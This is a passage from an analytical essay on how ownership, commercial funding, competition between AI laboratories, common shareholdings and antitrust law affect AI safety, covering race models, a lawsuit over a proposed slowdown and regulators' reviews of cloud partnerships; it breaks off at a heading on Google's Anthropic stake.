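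The universities had no frontier models of their own but wrote two-thirds of the safety papers, so much safety research does not need commercial funding. Other researchers pay more attention to what the companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, and the true gap is probably wider, because the data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. But citations are only a rough guide to value, since a paper explaining how a famous product works will attract them whether or not it improves safety.

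Company researchers concentrate on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. Their work on bias has had little influence compared with that of universities, and they have published very little about what happens after people start using the products. Among the papers on behaviour, neither companies nor universities had any on addiction or attachment to chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since research into these harms could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and a philosophy that ranks possible future catastrophes above present harms.

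Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because the universities did only slightly better on high-risk subjects. This is partly because outside researchers rarely see the companies' records of how people use their models. The pattern still counts against the view in one respect, since revenue seems to fund research into the dangers of future models much more readily than research into the products that earn it.

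The count leaves out nonprofits such as METR, so it cannot show how much donor funding achieves. It also leaves out any work that companies chose not to publish.

### Whether good practice spreads

Anthropic's leaders call the third claim the "race to the top". Early on, they said little about how it would work. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the company had not explained why other laboratories would take any notice of its safety work, or why its own founders, funders and staff would resist their strong incentives to speed up.

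Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

This mechanism is believable because a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to a company. But Amodei is asking for the testimony that he then treats as persuasive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates will praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, giving rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

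The best evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices is the spread of safety frameworks, published policies that tie a model's capabilities to tests and safeguards. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. In a review of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within months, and that some companies had added filters like its own to block questions about bioweapons. It also reported that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks.

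In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach replies that similar policies at other companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. The timing slightly weakens this objection, since Anthropic's rivals published their first frameworks before the law required any, although they may have seen the requirement coming. The filters are better evidence than the frameworks because, unlike a policy document, they can block paying customers who ask innocent questions.

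Anthropic admitted that other parts of the plan had failed. It had hoped that companies and governments would act together once a model crossed a danger threshold. But its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed one, and governments moved slowly. Anthropic also concluded that it might not be able to provide the strictest safeguards alone, and it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of what others did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

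That rewriting provides a test of the third claim, because if companies copy Anthropic when it tightens its rules, they may also copy it when it loosens them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI hoped that rivals would imitate the new risk reports, but feared that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The third claim would be seriously weakened if rivals adopted only the least demanding practices, or followed Anthropic mainly when it loosened its rules.

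### What customers pay for

Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety work and sales to large companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability." In a survey of 820 decision-makers described in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform*, 55% of organisations named reliability and made-up answers as a top difficulty in adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security.

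According to its prospectus, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending over $100,000, and its net revenue retention was around 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent a year before. These figures don't show whether customers were paying for safety or capability. Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributed largely to users disliking several Claude models while a rival model from OpenAI impressed them. If he is right, customers choose models mostly for their quality.

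"Reliability" also covers only part of safety. A bank wants correct answers and no leaks, and work on honesty and predictable behaviour helps with both. The bank gains nothing directly from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen, or from a three-month delay while researchers check whether a model is deceiving them. The business case for a safeguard is therefore strong when it protects the customer but weak when it protects only other people. A fair test would be whether large buyers stay with a more cautious supplier when a less cautious one offers a better model at the same price.

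Caution can also lose business. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its stance on safety may bring heightened scrutiny and disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company's dispute with the Department of Defense had already shown that a very large customer could object to its limits.

### Speeding up the frontier

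A company that must stay at the frontier to do safety research has to keep building stronger models, and each one pushes its rivals to move faster. OpenAI's leaders acknowledged this risk in 2019 and said they would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. Anthropic called this a "difficult trade-off" in 2023 and said it generally did not publish research that would make models more capable. It also said that after training the first Claude in spring 2022, it had kept the model for safety research and released it only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

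This was real restraint, but it came from a company with almost no revenue. By September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive was warning about, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned that month and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in The State of AI).

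Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But he argues that powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part, because several organisations can now build it, some of them in authoritarian states, and that the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, that it now wants the whole industry to slow down, and that it would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

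The last promise is hard to rely on, because Anthropic warned in 2023 that signs of such a situation "may be sudden and hard to spot". The argument that AI is coming anyway is stronger, but it justifies investment less than supporters want. Some people who invested in Anthropic out of concern about AI say that its founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, so their own investment hardly sped up AI development. If so, it also did little to make the safety research possible.

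Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety practice, and drawing other companies into both races. He considers even its best safety practice badly inadequate, so he thinks improving practice in exchange for intensifying the race to superintelligence is a bad trade. The trade also seems avoidable to him, since a company can run a "race to the top" on safety from second place or while tied for first. Amodei agrees that the strategy works from behind, though he considers it less effective there.

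Commercial funding makes it difficult for a company to accept falling behind its rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, gets only brief mentions.

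Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that risks, including catastrophe and rogue agents, take up about 30% of the prospectus, but that Anthropic counts them only as costs to its shareholders. Securities lawyers write prospectuses that way, so the tone may reveal little about what the founders believe. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does describe the company's legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety.

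Still, Mowshowitz's complaint matters because the case for commercial funding depends on investors tolerating expensive caution. Investors who thought they were buying into a normal company are more likely to resist the first long delay, and would have more grounds to complain about it, than investors who expected large sacrifices.

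## The view that rivalry matters more than ownership

Even if Anthropic's investors were willing to pay for a three-month delay, the company could lose customers to any rival that released a comparable model during it. According to the third view, this fear of being overtaken causes most of the harm to safety. A non-profit, a listed company and a division of Google would all cut their safeguards if they expected a competitor to win by cutting its own, so changing their owners would do little to improve safety.

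Many people inside the companies describe their position this way. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed a petition urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta thought no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Those four companies have very different owners, so the shared complaint is some evidence for the view, though weak, because people who own shares in a fast-growing company would probably rather blame its competitors than its investors. The pressure also has limits. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and OpenAI did so without waiting for anyone else.

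### A race with a single winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

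A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss a team feels when another wins. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

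The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

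s = µ/(en)

If µ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams settle on a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team wants this result, because if both chose complete safety, each would win just as often and there would be no disasters. But either team could then improve its chances of winning by cutting safety a little.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it loses, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore won't try to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. In the table, k stands for en − e + 1.

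| What teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Their own capability, x | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, for the leader | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to that |

Setting µ to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
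|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. A later paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, similarly shows that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take safety risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

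Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

The model's strongest support for this view is that these formulas do not include ownership. A non-profit and a for-profit company with the same enmity would take the same risks. A non-profit might even take more if its founders distrusted their rivals as much as OpenAI's founders distrusted Google.

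But ownership can affect rivalry. An investor who also owns part of a rival has less reason to fear that rival winning than an investor whose shares would become worthless. Karpf treats the race for market share and the race for investors' cash as a single problem. The two seem hard to measure separately, because companies try to win customers partly to attract investors, and use investors' money to win more customers.

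The model also assumes that one team takes the whole prize. So far, several companies have sold similar products at the same time, and a company that is behind in the spring can lead by the autumn. Companies therefore probably feel less pressure to win each release than the model implies, although one that expected AI to start improving itself rapidly might see the next few years as a race with only one winner.

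### When rivals hold back

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. This changes one of the main conclusions, because rivals who care only about profit may then slow down without anyone forcing them to.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk can grow as that firm moves further past the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

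A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, β, with its rival's, so profits grow at α − β when both race. Racing brings faster growth but may end in disaster, while moving in step with the threshold brings slower growth and no risk. Take two firms that are level with the threshold, and let the risk jump to a constant yearly rate λ as soon as either passes it. Pacing together is then more profitable than racing together when:

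λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

If racing raised profits by 20% a year and safety advanced at half the maximum speed, pacing would pay better once the risk of disaster exceeded about 10% a year.

A firm cannot tell from this comparison what its rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, both firms race, and when it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. At intermediate risk, either can happen, because each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects restraint. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, though even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

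In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and firms hold back only when they are ahead or level. A trailing firm's racing therefore does not prove that restraint has failed. This pattern also means that the leading firm has the most influence over how dangerous the race becomes.

Secrecy has the opposite effect from the one in the 2013 model. A firm that can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. Both results can be true because a team making a single choice uses knowledge of its rivals to decide how much to gamble, while firms in a long race use it to check that the others are still holding back. The second case seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which release new models every few months and react to each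 other's releases. This gives a reason for the first step in Amodei's plan to slow the industry, in which every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it and verify its commitments.

The hopeful result holds only if firms see the danger clearly and expect to lose their own profits in a disaster. Real companies disagree about how large the danger is, and a company that thinks it is small will keep racing.

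*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that companies may race even when the expected result, after allowing for the risk, is a loss. It considers a race in which nearly the whole prize goes to whoever deploys first. If a disaster would harm every company equally no matter which one caused it, the harm is the same whether a company goes first or lets a rival do so, and only the prize affects its choice. The paper proposes that the winner promise a share of its gains to everyone else. If the share is large enough, going first is no longer worth the danger.

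### When one rival owns part of another

Shares in a rival also divide the prize, and Google already holds 13.4% of Anthropic. In the standard theory of common ownership, a firm that owns a share b of a rival maximises:

own profit + b × the rival's profit

As an invented example, suppose that rushing out a new Gemini model would earn Google $1 billion and cost Anthropic $8 billion. Google would go ahead if it had no stake in Anthropic. But its 13.4% stake means it would also bear $1.07 billion of Anthropic's loss, so rushing would leave it about $70 million worse off.

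The result is sensitive to the assumed loss and stake. Rushing becomes profitable for Google again if Anthropic's loss is less than about $7.5 billion, or if Google's stake is nearer 10%, its approximate size once Anthropic's outstanding options and notes become shares. In general, a 13.4% stake changes Google's decision only if the rush hurts Anthropic at least about seven and a half times as much as it helps Google.

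Ordinary competition rarely has such lopsided effects, because a customer who switches from Claude to Gemini brings Google roughly the revenue that Anthropic loses. Such effects might come from a price war, or from an accident that turned customers and governments against the whole industry. Google's stake in Anthropic should therefore give it little reason to be less hasty in everyday competition, but more reason to avoid risks that could harm the whole industry. Google's contracts to sell Anthropic computing capacity add to this effect, because Anthropic could not pay for that capacity if it failed.

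In the 2013 model's terms, owning part of a rival reduces enmity, e. A company that owns a share b of its rival gets b instead of nothing when the rival wins, so e falls from 1 to 1 − b. If two companies each owned 13.4% of the other, and neither knew its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster at µ = 1 would fall from 50% to 42%.

In reality, Google owns a stake in Anthropic but Anthropic owns no Google shares, so the stake does not directly change Anthropic's incentives. A rush that earned Anthropic $1 billion and cost Google $8 billion would still be worth $1 billion to Anthropic. The stake could help indirectly, because a leader in the 2013 model can take more precautions when the team behind it is less desperate to win. If Anthropic led Google by 0.3 and both knew it, Google's stake would raise Anthropic's safety level in the model from 0.30 to about 0.35.

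All of this assumes that Google's managers consider gains and losses on the company's Anthropic shares when they schedule a model's release. They may not, because the people responsible for Gemini are more likely to be judged on Gemini's success than on the value of an investment that another part of the company manages.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are in a different position, because each owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. They might profit if the two companies competed less fiercely, but they do not run either one, so someone inside OpenAI or Anthropic would have to act on that interest. Google, by contrast, can slow down Gemini without anyone's permission. Nvidia may not even want less competition, since it sells chips to both companies.

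### Evidence from airlines and cereals

Economists disagree about whether common ownership changes what firms do. The best-known study concerns American airlines, several of which have the same fund managers among their largest shareholders. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that tickets on the average route cost 3% to 7% more than they would if the airlines had separate owners. They also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a rival fund manager, which increased common ownership more on some routes than on others for reasons that had little to do with air fares. Fares rose more on the routes where common ownership increased more.

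Critics object to the study's measure of common ownership, which combines data on who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Passenger shares can move with prices for many reasons other than ownership, such as a change in demand. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reanalysed the evidence and traced the measure's link with prices to passenger shares rather than ownership. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that a model in which each firm maximises its own profit fitted prices better than one in which it also takes into account its shareholders' other holdings.

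Another objection is that fund managers do not set air fares and have no obvious way to make airlines raise them. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) found in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* that executives' pay depends less on their own firm's performance where common ownership is greater. This gives executives less reason to compete hard, so the researchers suggest that fund managers do not need to influence fares directly.

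Google's incentive is more direct than a fund manager's, because Google makes the competing product itself. But even firm evidence of higher prices would be little help in judging safety, because a company under less competitive pressure can either spend longer on testing or keep the extra profit. A better test for AI would be whether Google responds less aggressively to Anthropic's releases than to OpenAI's, since it has no comparable stake in OpenAI.

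### Whether the law lets companies slow down together

An agreement between the companies would do far more than a minority stake. If they are racing only because each expects the others to race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, talking might be enough to slow them all down. US antitrust law makes such talks risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it.

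In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applied these rules to joint safety work, including several ways of pausing development.

| What the companies do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share reports of incidents, build models for safety tests | Low |
| Share release dates or pricing plans | Higher, because it makes collusion easier |
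| Pause separately, with no express or implied agreement | Low |
| Pause whenever a shared auditor finds a dangerous model at any of them | Uncertain; independent, objective tests would help their case |
| Sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because it limits output |
| Pause because the law requires it | None |

Companies already cooperate in some ways that carry little antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for refusing to share tests or incident reports. Felstead nevertheless thinks legal uncertainty discourages cooperation. In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they would judge collaboration between competitors. Private plaintiffs can also sue, even if the agencies don't object, and may win three times their losses.

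A slowdown is harder to defend than joint testing, even under the more lenient rule, because its main benefit is fewer disasters, which is not a benefit to competition. One of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that a 1978 Supreme Court decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition. In that case, the Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

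The risk became concrete in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. He conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that, two days after Amodei wrote that certain conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

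On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) notes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and, as Stan points out, do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Whatever the court decides, other companies will have noticed that plaintiffs can cite a request for permission as evidence.

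The companies' best defence may be that they never made an agreement. Courts have not treated parallel behaviour by rivals as a violation when each firm acts independently. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is independent, since each firm holds back for its own profit. But it is harder to claim independence after weeks of joint work and a public exchange of intentions.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress had enacted neither exemption by the time the consumers sued.

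Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two antitrust agencies, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Speaking personally, he argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

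Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to give clearer guidance. A company can already ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a planned collaboration. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Felstead's proposals are narrower than a general antitrust exemption. One would copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. Another would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to add an exception for joint pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. The act already guarantees that courts will judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages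 to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. But it does not cover agreements to restrict output, so it probably does not protect a joint pause.

Ferguson's objection is much weaker against an exception like that than against a general permission to slow down. It does not apply to the simplest solution, which is for a government to order the pause itself. Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private slowdown, but companies that pause because the law requires it do not violate the Sherman Act.

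## The view that large technology firms gain too much market power

The fourth view is that a large technology firm can get most of what it would gain from buying an AI company through a minority stake and a cloud contract, without the legal scrutiny that a purchase would bring. AI companies that plan to slow down together can end up in court, but competition authorities have found it much harder to act on these stakes and contracts. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned in 2023 that AI could entrench the firms that already dominate the industry. For safety, the worry is that fewer independent organisations will build advanced AI and judge whether it is safe.

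### What FTC staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and internal analyses. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied documents until that September, and FTC staff reported on them in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The FTC blacked out or anonymised much of the published version to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership contained a particular right.

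| Subject | What the partnerships gave the cloud firms |
|---|---|
| Consultation | In at least one case, a chance to advise the AI company; in at least one, advance notice of important decisions |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider; other terms limited what AI companies could offer rival clouds |
| Spending | Anthropic promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google |
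| Technology | Access to models and development methods, in some cases with rights to test or sell them |
| Business information | In at least one case, customer numbers and weekly revenue trends |

The internal documents show why the cloud firms wanted these rights. One firm described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some partners exchanged engineers, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one company had said publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately, but documents from several companies linked the two.

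One contract term could directly affect safety. In at least one partnership, the AI company could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A cautious company might want to release the model on its own service first, to watch how people used it before other businesses built products on it. The FTC's staff did not discuss this possibility or give an example of a company that wanted to stagger a release and could not.

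FTC staff presented the harms to competition as "areas to watch" rather than as findings. Cloud firms might favour their partners when chips were scarce, and the partnerships might concentrate skilled researchers in a few firms. AI companies might find it too expensive to change suppliers, and cloud firms might use confidential information to build competing products. Staff had some evidence for the concern about scarce chips. In 2023 one cloud firm wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. But staff did not know whether the shortage had continued, and they said that measuring any effect on competition would require evidence from other companies.

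Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, partly dissented from the study when he was a commissioner. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the study's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

OpenAI now buys computing capacity from several suppliers, and Anthropic uses all three large cloud providers. Exclusivity is therefore less of a concern than it was, but long-term spending commitments are a greater one. In 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. Its current minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year.

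### When a partnership counts as a merger

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further than the FTC and asked whether five AI deals were legally mergers. UK law sets three conditions:

1. Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy through votes, board seats or its dependence on a supplier or lender. Above that is "de facto control", the ability to determine its policy, and then a controlling interest. Moving up a level counts as a new change of control.
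2. The deal must be large enough. At the time of the Anthropic cases, the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to their share.
3. The CMA must act within four months of the deal's completion or of the important facts becoming known, whichever is later, although it can sometimes extend this period.

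Only if a deal meets all three conditions can the CMA go on to decide whether it would substantially reduce competition.

| Deal | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French AI company | May 2024 | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but harmless to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small to review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not open to review |
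| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence, but no new change of control |

Amazon had the right to consult Anthropic on significant business issues and to hear first about any possible takeover, so that it could make a counteroffer. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA considered whether these rights gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic. It did not have to decide, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not reach a 25% share. Anthropic has since grown enough that it would almost certainly pass a £70 million turnover test today, but the CMA would still need a recent change of control to review.

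### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The same timing problem arose with OpenAI. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI mattered commercially, the deadline for investigating had passed. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the only remaining question was whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control. The CMA began looking into this in December 2023, after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive.

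They considered three possible sources of control:

- **Money and governance.** Microsoft had few formal rights and could not appoint directors. But internal documents showed that it had used its position as the largest investor to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.
- **Computing power.** As OpenAI's only supplier, Microsoft could put significant pressure on it. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of this exclusivity, which made OpenAI less dependent.
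- **Technology rights.** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did, however, agree to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices.

The CMA closed the case after concluding that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had found other investors and suppliers and sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* quoted the CMA's head of mergers, Joel Bamford, who warned against reading the decision as a "clean bill of health" on competition. Critics linked the decision to political pressure on the agency.

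This case is the best evidence for the claim that partnerships escape scrutiny. Microsoft had influenced a leading AI company for more than five years, and the UK's merger authority never assessed whether competition had suffered.

The case provides less evidence about safety, because the legal test concerns a company's behaviour in the market. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. It also initially said that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but Microsoft later contradicted this. OpenAI's claim about safety work may still be true, but the published decision contains no independent evidence for it.

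### How Microsoft hired Inflection's team

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman, who was also a Microsoft director. The company trained its own models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted for its emotional intelligence. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit.

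On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues, but the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) shows that it had hired almost the whole team. Suleyman became head of Microsoft's new consumer AI division. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It increased Inflection's credit and lent back some of the former employees to help keep it running. The CMA redacted the sums, but Bloomberg reported at the time that Microsoft was paying about $650 million.

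Microsoft argued that this was ordinary recruitment. Each employee had chosen whether to accept an offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. UK law distinguishes buying a business from buying "bare assets", such as equipment or individual workers, that a company could acquire separately, and Microsoft said it had bought only the latter.

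The CMA disagreed. It considered the development team the core of the business because AI models soon become outdated unless people keep improving them. Microsoft had acquired a team with shared knowledge, established projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of people individually. The team continued at least its consumer AI work inside Microsoft. Hiring the team with its know-how would have been enough to make the deal a merger, and the licence strengthened the case.

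The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection did not have enough UK revenue, so the CMA used shares of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of visits, including at most 5% for Inflection. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it had found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. That finding came too late for the CMA to review the OpenAI partnership, but it helped the CMA establish that it could review the Inflection deal.

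Officials then cleared the deal because Pi was a weak competitor. It had struggled to gain or keep users, and rivals could easily copy its emotional style if customers came to value it. In August 2024 what remained of Inflection announced limits on free use of Pi as it turned to business customers.

The decision established that hiring a team and licensing its technology can count as a merger in the UK, which may affect similar deals by Google and Amazon. But merger law protects competition, and the loss of a small laboratory can affect safety even if customers hardly notice. In July 2023, Inflection was one of the first seven companies to make voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. Less than a year later, most of the people who would have carried out those commitments worked for Microsoft, also one of the seven.

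### The demand that Google sell its Anthropic stake

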